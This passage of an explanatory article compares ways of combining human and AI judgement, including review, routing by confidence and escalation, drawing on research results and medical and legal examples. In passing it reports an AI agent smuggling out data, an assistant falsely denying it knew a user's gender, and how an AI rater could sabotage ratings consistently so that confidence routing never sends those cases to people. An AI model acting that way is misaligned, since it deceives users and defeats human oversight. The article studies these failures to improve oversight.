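| Human wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

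A perfect selector would score 78.0%, almost 13 points more than the AI alone. The opportunity and the risk are close to those in the invented set of 1,000 cases, where they were 10% and 15%. But the human and the AI are both wrong on 22.0% of the real questions, compared with 5% of the invented ones. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 13% of the real questions.

The errors of the two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, overlapped more with each other than with people's errors. Shi and colleagues measured the overlap as a correlation, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if both members fail on exactly the same questions. It was 0.41 between people and the models and 0.60 between the two models. A perfect selector would score 78–79% with people and either model, but only 75% with the two models. People were therefore a more useful partner for Sonnet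 than Gemini was, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. Steyvers and colleagues had found the same pattern with image classifiers.

People and AI also made different kinds of mistakes. In one set of questions, a simulated trading agent received insider tips and then reported to its manager. People correctly judged 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive, and the reverse happened with only two. But Sonnet caught four deceptive reports that people missed. On household tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people would have accepted.

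The size of the opportunity depends partly on how the researchers chose the datasets. They looked for tasks on which an AI scored below 70% in a trial run, and often rejected datasets because the AI already scored nearly perfectly. One rejected task was finding hidden backdoors in code, where the AI scored 95.8%. Developers therefore shouldn't expect people to correct 12.7% of an AI's answers on every kind of safety work.

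### Assisted people correct fewer AI errors

Shi and colleagues tried to discourage people from copying the AI. For the first kind of help, they showed people up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order and without the AI's confidence. For subtask delegation, they had the AI explain how each smaller question related to the overall task.

Overall accuracy changed little. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtask delegation. But people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors:

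| Type of help | Questions counted | Human accuracy without help | Human accuracy with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | Those Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtask delegation | Those Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

On questions the AI got right, human accuracy rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 points with subtask delegation.

Showing people candidate answers makes them less useful to a team that chooses between a human answer and an AI answer. Such a team already has the AI's right answers, so people add to its score only when they are right and the AI is wrong. With candidate answers, the share of questions that only people get right falls from 12.7% to about 7%. Even a selector that always picks the right answer when one is available would therefore gain much less from people's answers, and its score falls from 78% to about 72%.

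In one conversation, an AI assistant gave a user an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male. When the user asked about this, the assistant claimed to have no information about their gender. All three people who judged this claim without help correctly called it deceptive. Two of the three people with help chose the wrong answer, even though they saw both possible answers and the reason given for the right one pointed to the assumption.

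When the AI's top candidate was wrong but another was right, people who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time in the dataset on deceptive messages and 16% of the time in the dataset on users' preferences.

Subtask delegation often left people with little to do. On the cultural questions, the AI filled in 96% of the subtask answers, so people were mostly doing AI-first review. On FACTS, where each question needs several facts, this could lead people to different answers. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was a set number of years after those of two other people. Three raters started from different facts that the AI had filled in, and each chose a different wrong director.

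These comparisons are observational. The researchers collected ratings with and without help in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. Some groups were also small. The unassisted ratings for the household robot tasks came from only 11 people, so a few unusually good or bad raters could have affected that comparison.

Small technical faults can also distort such comparisons. The software that read people's answers discarded about a quarter of the unassisted ratings on the cultural questions, but almost none of those made with subtask delegation. Until the researchers fixed this, it accounted for most of the apparent benefit of delegation on this dataset. They haven't released the human ratings, to protect the raters' anonymity, so other researchers can't fully check the results.

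Some of the answers treated as correct are doubtful. In one transcript, an AI agent smuggled out data, but the dataset labelled its behaviour as not suspicious, so people who agreed with the AI that the agent looked suspicious were marked wrong.

Still, the main pattern is plausible. It appeared with both kinds of help, and the fact-checkers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict also did worse on the sentences the AI got wrong.

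### Why routing gained so little

Routing questions between people and AI helps only if a rule can identify the questions that people are more likely than the AI to get right. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pair. For each combination, they chose the routing policy that did best on the test questions, which gives routing an unfair advantage. Even so, the team scored on average 0.3 percentage points below its better member alone.

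One simple rule uses the human answer if the three people agreed with one another more than the AI's five attempts did, and the AI's answer otherwise. Combining Sonnet with unaided people this way scored 67.9% across all 3,163 test questions, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 64.6% for people alone. The team was complementary, but it gained only 0.9 of the 12 points available.

The two results differ partly because the 260 comparisons use the better member on each dataset as the baseline, which is a harder standard. On the cultural questions, for example, the same rule scored 70.0% with Gemini and people, above Gemini's 67.0% but below the people's 71.0%. A developer who knew that people were better at these questions could have sent all of them to people.

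The AI's stated confidence carried some information. Its discrimination was 73% for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, where chance is 50%. Calibration didn't necessarily improve discrimination.

Consistent AI errors are especially hard for a router to catch. On the unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts on 39 questions that people got right. A routing rule based on agreement among the attempts keeps the AI's answer on all 39.

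The researchers also had another language model decide who should answer each question. Its instructions described the kinds of question on which people had done better in the study by Xu and colleagues. On average, the team scored about a point below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The kinds of question on which people do better may differ from one set of tasks to another.

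Some of the most important corrections were the hardest to find. In the three datasets on robot safety, deception and sabotage, the agreement rule and two versions of the language-model router all missed about 59% of the available human corrections, compared with 3–4% in the other five datasets.

Access to the AI's internal workings didn't solve the problem either. The researchers trained several methods to predict errors from the internal activity of Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model with openly available weights. None consistently beat whichever was better, the model or the people.

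### Why fact-checking worked better

The table compares the three studies when people worked without AI help. For the safety study, it uses Sonnet and the simple agreement rule.

| | Fact-checking | Mixed questions | Mostly safety tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions scored | 1,918 | 952 | 3,163 |
| People alone | 80.6% | 49.9% | 64.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 67.0% |
| Routed team | 89.3% | 69.3% | 67.9% |
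| Gain over the AI | 1.6 points | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |

The gains in the later studies also came mostly from factual questions. On the mixed questions, most of the gain came from FACTS Search. In the safety study, the cultural questions and FACTS accounted for almost all of the 0.9-point gain, while smaller gains and losses on the other six datasets cancelled out.

Factual questions may suit routing because people can often look up the answer. Also, when an AI hasn't learned a fact, its answers may vary between attempts, which lowers its confidence and sends the question to a person. But an AI that has learned the wrong criteria for deception can make the same mistake every time, so its confidence may stay high and the question may not reach a person.

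The fact-checking AI also had an unusually useful confidence signal. When its confidence was below the threshold, its accuracy fell much further than people's did. Each attempt included its own web search, so disagreement between attempts may have reflected conflicting or missing evidence.

Search also affected how much the AI could help people. In the fact-checking study, the AI passed on pages and quotations that people might not have found themselves. The assistants in the safety study couldn't search, although the AI models in the comparison could on FACTS and the cultural questions. On FACTS, candidate answers lowered human accuracy by 26.3 points. People may have accepted the assistants' guesses instead of searching for themselves, but the researchers don't know how many people searched.

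The kind of help also differed. Xu et al. and Shi et al. gave people possible or partial answers, and neither tested evidence without a verdict. Their results therefore don't contradict the finding that evidence can help people without causing over-reliance, but they make it less likely that showing the AI's answers in a different format would be enough.

Evidence-only help might work for safety tasks if an AI picked out the relevant passages of a long transcript and left the verdict to the person. But choosing the passages also takes judgement, and an AI that doesn't recognise a deceptive message may leave it out. A rater who sees only the selected passages may not know what is missing, whereas a person using web search can look for other sources.

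Routing by confidence would also do little to protect against an AI rater that sabotaged the ratings. It could give a case the same wrong rating on every attempt, and the rule would then never send that case to a person. To catch this, a developer would have to send people some cases on which the AI is confident.

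## How should one choose an arrangement for a given task?

Routing worked for fact-checking partly because the AI was least confident on sentences where people did better. An organisation can't assume its own AI will behave the same way, so it should measure this before choosing an arrangement.

### Measuring both members first

The simplest way to start is to have people and the AI answer the same sample of cases separately, then fill in a four-cell table like the one for the invented set. Old records are rarely suitable for this, because staff who already work with the AI have usually seen its answers.

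The sample has to be fairly large. If the human is right and the AI is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, the true share of such cases could be anywhere from about 5% to 17%. With 100 of 1,000 cases, the range narrows to about 8–12%.

Some tasks have no answer key, but organisations have experts who can judge AI output by the standards they apply to their own work, and Cho and Sun build on this. Two experts should mark some of the same cases because they may disagree, as the physicians who rated visits at Penda often did.

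The four counts rule out some arrangements. If only the human is right in 1% of cases, choosing between the two answers can add at most one percentage point to the AI's score, and a reviewer could easily lose more than that by overriding correct AI answers. If both are wrong in a large share of cases, the organisation should look for new information to give the human and the AI, because choosing better between two wrong answers won't help.

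The organisation can then test whether something known before human review, such as the AI's confidence, the agreement between its repeated attempts, or the type of case, helps to find the AI's errors. It sorts the cases into groups by this signal and compares human and AI accuracy within each group. In the invented set of 1,000 cases, the person did better than the AI on the 200 lowest-confidence cases, so deferring those cases to the person was worthwhile. If people don't beat the AI in any group, routing by that signal can't improve on the AI. The organisation should choose the cut-off on half the cases and score it on the other half, to avoid the threshold problem in the fact-checking study.

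Review or escalation may still be an option when a signal fails this test. A reviewer may notice a mistake in a draft that no confidence score would have revealed. But the organisation needs a pilot to learn how people will react to the AI's answer and how they will work when they get only the hard cases, because answers collected separately don't show either.

A good pilot records both the AI's original answer and the final one, so that the organisation can count how often people corrected a wrong answer and how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one. It also assigns staff or cases at random to the new arrangement or the old one. It should last long enough for people to get used to the work, since the fact-checking raters improved considerably with practice.

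### The arrangements on the same 1,000 cases

The table brings together the results for the invented set from the earlier sections.

| Arrangement | Right answers | Compared with the AI alone | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 850 | – | None |
| Person alone | 800 | −50 | 1,000 decisions |
| AI-first review | 890 | +40 | 1,000 checks |
| Routing by deferral | 880 | +30 | 200 decisions |
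| Human-first escalation | 875 | +25 | 1,000 decisions and 250 second looks |
| Second person settles disagreements | 875 | +25 | 1,250 decisions |
| Routing by delegation | 830 | −20 | 1,000 first looks and 500 decisions |

This ranking depends on the rates assumed for each arrangement, so it doesn't show that review is generally best. Review comes first because the reviewer corrects 60 of the AI's 150 errors and changes 20 right answers to wrong ones. If the reviewer corrected only 30 errors, perhaps because of boredom or because checking wasn't rewarded, the score would fall to 860, and deferral, escalation and the second-person rule would all score higher.

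The amount of human work matters too. Review gets 10 more cases right than deferral, but a person has to handle 800 more cases, or 80 for each extra right answer. If each takes two minutes, that is 2 hours and 40 minutes of work to prevent one error. This would be worth doing to catch an overlooked tumour, but not to correct a mislabelled product photo.

However, checking a draft may be faster than deciding a case from scratch. If it takes a fifth of the time, 1,000 checks take as long as 200 decisions, and review yields the 10 extra answers without extra work. The pilot should therefore time people as well as score them.

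### Predicting designs without trying them all

An organisation can't pilot every design. It could automate 20% of cases or 60%, and it could show people an exact probability, a coloured light or nothing. Agarwal and colleagues developed a way to predict how accurate such designs will be from a single experiment.

The method applies to yes/no questions, such as whether a statement is true. It needs an AI that gives a calibrated probability $x$ that the statement is true. In the experiment, people see this probability for many statements and classify each one as true or false. The curve $V(x)$ is the fraction they classify correctly at each value of $x$.

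An AI deciding alone would answer "true" when $x$ is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below, so it would be right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$. The AI should decide when this is higher than $V(x)$, the accuracy of people who have seen its probability. At $x = 0.5$, the AI alone is right half the time, but people in the experiment were right 62% of the time, so a person should decide.

If the AI decides a share $q$ of the cases and people decide the rest, the predicted accuracy is

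$$q \times \text{average of } \max(x, 1-x) + (1-q) \times \text{average of } V(x)$$

The left-hand average covers the cases the AI decides, and the right-hand one covers the probabilities shown to people.

The method can also predict the effect of vaguer information. Suppose the software shows people only that a statement belongs to an uncertain group, and 57% of the statements in that group are true. The predicted accuracy is then $V(0.57)$, or 64%.

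This step assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the average probability that the information conveys, and not on the wording or the mix of cases behind the average. $V$ is then a "sufficient statistic", meaning that the designer needs to know nothing else about how people behave. The curve already includes any effect of people making less effort when the AI is confident, or trusting it too little.

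#### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the curve from 1,501 people in the United States, who each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. The people could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, had no internet access. Overall, people who saw the AI's probability were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone.

The averages were similar, but the results differed greatly between cases. People did better than the AI when it gave a probability between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range. Some people were far too sure of themselves. Of the statements that people called definitely false, 29% were true.

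The researchers used the curve to design several arrangements, then tested them on 2,000 other people. Each person worked under all five in a random order. The human time in the table is an average over all statements, including those the AI decided.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
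| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability for each | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything without AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The predictions were off by at most 1.6 points, and the method correctly identified the best design. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about improved accuracy by 2.6 points compared with showing people its probability for every case, and it more than halved their work. Also showing people the probability for the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, and made them four seconds slower per statement.

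The 73.5% is just the result of the original experiment, which used the same design. The result fell to 72.3% with new people, which suggests that predictions can be wrong even when the design stays the same.

The prediction for people without AI help was too low for a different reason. The method assumed that telling people only that about 65% of statements were true would be like showing them a series of statements that each had a 65% probability. This assumption was slightly wrong because the actual set included many statements on which the AI was confident, and these were somewhat easier for people too.

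The method predicted people's accuracy much better than a common approach to designing deferral because it takes into account that people respond to what they are shown. The common approach uses their accuracy without the AI. When people saw that the AI had rated a statement likely to be false, they were 73% accurate, as the new method predicted. The common approach would have predicted 61%.

Agarwal and colleagues didn't test designs in which people answer before seeing the AI's answer and a rule then combines the two. They estimated that the best possible rule for combining people's stated probabilities with the AI's would score 75.3%, barely more than the best design they tested. But people gave those probabilities after seeing the AI's, so combining fully independent answers might score higher.

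The curve may also look different for experts. These participants' main fault was overconfidence, whereas the radiologists in Agarwal's earlier study gave too little weight to the AI's information but weren't overconfident. A hospital would have to estimate the curve with its own doctors.

#### What happens when the AI improves

An organisation can use the same curve to predict whether it should change the arrangement when a better AI becomes available. It only has to run the new AI on some statements and see how often it gives each probability. In August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, a newer OpenAI model.

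| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best predicted design | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases sent to people in that design | 45.5% | 13.9% |

These figures are predictions for a sample of 5,000 statements, so those for GPT-4o differ slightly from the experimental results. With the newer model, having people decide every case would lower accuracy by more than three points compared with the AI alone. Sending them one case in seven would still raise accuracy, but by less than half a point.

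Even that small gain is doubtful. The researchers checked 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors and found that in 12 of them the answer key was wrong or ambiguous, so correcting the key could erase a gain of less than half a point. The predictions also assume that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to one from GPT-4o, which nobody has tested.

### When patient risk changes the best order

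The best order of AI and human can depend on which errors matter most, and accuracy doesn't capture this because it treats all errors alike. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) describes research by Dai and Singh on whether an AI or a specialist should assess patients first. For low-risk patients, Dai and Singh recommend using the AI first, as a gatekeeper, which prevents unnecessary treatment. For high-risk patients, they recommend using it after the specialist, as a second opinion, which reduces missed diagnoses.

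An example shows why risk can matter. Suppose the AI and the specialist each detect 90% of sick patients and wrongly flag 10% of healthy ones, and their errors are independent. With the AI as gatekeeper, a patient is treated only if both flag the case. With the AI as second opinion, suppose a flag from either is enough.

| Per 1,000 patients | Missed illnesses | Unnecessary treatments |
|---|---|---|
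| Low risk (10 sick), AI as gatekeeper | 2 | 10 |
| Low risk (10 sick), AI as second opinion | 0 | 188 |
| High risk (500 sick), AI as gatekeeper | 95 | 5 |
| High risk (500 sick), AI as second opinion | 5 | 95 |

In the low-risk group, the second opinion prevents about two missed illnesses but leads to 178 more unnecessary treatments. It is the better choice only if missing an illness is about 100 times as bad as treating a healthy person. In the high-risk group, it is the better choice as long as missing an illness is worse than treating a healthy person.

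Dai and Singh also found that it was sometimes best not to use the AI at all for patients at intermediate risk, where uncertainty is greatest. The example can't explain this, because one of the two orders always does at least as well as the specialist alone. The reason may be how specialists respond to the AI, which the example leaves out.

Afroogh and colleagues extend the idea to other fields. They propose that AI should work alone on simple, low-risk tasks, assist people with intermediate ones, and criticise people's decisions on complex, high-risk ones. This is a sensible starting point, but they haven't tested it, and it fits poorly with some of their own evidence. They write that leaving AI out completely is never justified, although they cite Dai and Singh's finding that this is sometimes best.

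The scheme also doesn't account for whether a particular AI is good at the task. A high-risk task might suit an AI critic in principle, but the critic won't help much if half its criticisms are wrong, as they were in the clinics in Kano.

### How today's arrangement changes tomorrow's team

A pilot shows how well people work with the AI now, but the arrangement may change what they can do later. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) cites a field experiment in which students who used an ordinary GPT-4 interface did better while they had it, but worse than the control group after they lost it. A tutoring version of the same model, with guidance from teachers, largely avoided the problem.

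One of Heydari's models shows how such learning could change which arrangement is best. It has 25 equally common types of case. The AI always solves 20 of them and always fails on the other 5, its blind spots. At first, the person can solve 10 of the 20 types the AI solves and 1 of its 5 blind spots.

The organisation can either use the AI's answer (AI-led work) or have the person try every case as well (independent work). In independent work, the team keeps the right answer if either the person or the AI has it. The person's extra effort counts as a loss of 0.06 of a right answer per case.

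Each time an unfamiliar type that the AI can solve comes up, the person has a 50% chance of learning it under either option. But they can learn the types the AI can't solve only by working independently, because they learn nothing from the AI's wrong answers.

At the start, independent work isn't worth the effort. It raises the chance of a right answer from 0.80 to 0.84, but subtracting 0.06 for effort leaves a value of 0.78. The table shows the expected value of the next case after 30 cases of each kind of work.

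| First 30 cases | Blind spots the person can solve | Value if the next case is AI-led | Value if the next case is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-led | 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Independent | 2.8 on average | 0.80 | 0.85 |

After 30 cases, it looks sensible to keep the current arrangement, whether the person has been using the AI's answers or trying every case independently. An organisation that compared the two only after a period of AI-led work would conclude that independent work isn't worthwhile, without noticing that its earlier choice had made it so.

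Measuring the person's accuracy wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. In another version, Heydari continued both kinds of training until the person could solve 17 of the 25 types, or 68%. The best next step still depended on the kind of training, because the person trained by independent work could solve more of the types that the AI couldn't. The four-cell table would show this difference, since it counts the cases that only the human gets right.

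Heydari varied the cost of effort, the speed of learning and how much people learned about blind spots from AI-led work. In 23 of 135 combinations, the best next option depended on the earlier work. Heydari chose the range of values, and none came from measurements of people, so this result doesn't estimate how often the same would happen in real workplaces.

The model also favours independent work because it assumes the team always recognises which answer is right. Heydari tried eight versions in which the team sometimes failed to do so, and the reversal held in five. It disappeared, for example, when the team lost 5% of the AI's right answers and a fifth of the person's solutions to the blind spots.

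The reversal also applies only to the next case or so. With 14 or 30 cases still to come, independent work was the better next step after either history, because there was time to benefit from the learning. Learning should therefore count as part of what an arrangement produces, especially if the team will work together for a long time.

#### Where to spend scarce reviews

If reviewing also teaches people and improves the AI, the best place for the next review changes as both get better. In another of Heydari's simulations, an organisation can review only one stage of a three-stage process at a time, and the work succeeds only if all three stages do. Choosing the stage according to everyone's current ability produced 10.85% more net output than choosing at random, and 9.50% more than the best schedule fixed in advance.

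When each stage's output counted separately, those gains shrank to 2.80% and 2.43%. Tracking abilities is therefore most worthwhile when one weak stage can ruin the whole job.

#### A benchmark that gets worse

Skill loss can also make a declining team look successful. In Heydari's example, a team's score falls from 90 to 85 while the score of people working alone falls from 80 to 70, so the team's lead over unaided people grows from 10 points to 15. If the AI alone stays at 75, the team's lead over its better member stays at 10 points, which also hides the decline. An organisation should therefore track the team's score as well as its lead.

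An organization can find out what is going wrong by having people occasionally work without the AI and by planting known errors for them to find. If they catch the errors when a bonus depends on it, they had probably stopped trying rather than lost the skill, and better incentives may be enough. If they still miss them, they need practice or training.

### Do doctors lose skill after using AI?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the live video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

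*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a retrospective study of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the examinations from the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those from the three months after (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

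That is a worrying fall in such a short time, but the study had no control group. According to the review, the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have changed over time for seasonal or other reasons. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the loss of skill.

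A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
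|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was withdrawn, their results were not reliably different from their results before they had it, once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination. The researchers had expected the improvement to last, but the trial didn't show lasting learning.

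For the experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before it, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after adjustment. A drop that large is outside the Norwegian interval, so it is unlikely among the experienced doctors there. But the trials measured different outcomes, since not every polyp is an adenoma.

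The Norwegian trial also had no group that never used AI. The less experienced doctors did their last examinations more than a year after their first, and the extra practice could have masked some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The trial also tested doctors after the AI was gone, while the Polish study tested them when AI had become part of their routine. Doctors who expect to have AI again soon might look less carefully without it, even if they haven't lost any skill.

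The two studies together leave it uncertain whether using AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy. A hospital that relies on doctors when the AI fails should regularly test their unaided detection instead of assuming either result applies to them.

### Who answers for the result?

Some organisations can't choose on accuracy and cost alone, because the law requires human oversight. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices.

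The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system. The article specifically mentions that they should stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

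For systems that identify people remotely, such as by matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. This requirement resembles a fixed combination rule in which the AI and both people must agree.

The 2026 changes to the Act delayed these duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

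Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. A reviewer could have every power the article requires and still miss most errors. An organisation that complies therefore still has to measure whether its reviewers catch errors. The article also lets the amount of oversight vary with the risk and the setting, so it doesn't seem to require a person to check every answer. But an organisation that uses deferral would need a way to notice and reverse errors in the cases the AI decides alone, for example by having people check a random sample.

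#### Why an accuracy gain is not enough

Patients, loan applicants and regulators also need a reason to accept what a human-AI team decides. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that complementary team performance alone doesn't provide one.

Complementarity is relative, so a complementary team can still perform poorly. If a person is right 40% of the time, an AI 45% and the team 50%, the team is complementary, but nobody should rely on it for a diagnosis. An overall gain can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose a team gets 40 more cases right than the AI among 900 applicants from one group, but 10 fewer among 100 from another. The team gets 30 more cases right overall, but its accuracy for the smaller group is 10 percentage points lower than the AI's alone.

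Complementarity is also measured on past cases with known answers. It doesn't show whether a doctor should trust the AI about a particular patient, and it may no longer hold after a software update or a change of staff.

Ferrario and colleagues propose treating past complementarity as one piece of evidence that the team's way of working is reliable. Other evidence would include whether the results hold up after updates, whether the team is predicting the right thing, and whether the people involved are competent and properly supervised. A patient would then have grounds to accept a diagnosis because it came from a reliable process, even before anyone can check whether the diagnosis is right.

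They also want researchers to report how much time and effort a gain takes. If a team beats the AI only because people monitor it constantly or deliberate at length over each case, the arrangement may just have shifted the burden onto those people.

This seems right, but it still leaves organisations with hard choices. In the earlier escalation example where the AI alone got 970 of 1,000 cases right, the team got 911 right. A court or hospital might still want a person to make the first decision and answer for it, but it would have to justify 59 more errors per 1,000 cases to the people they affect.
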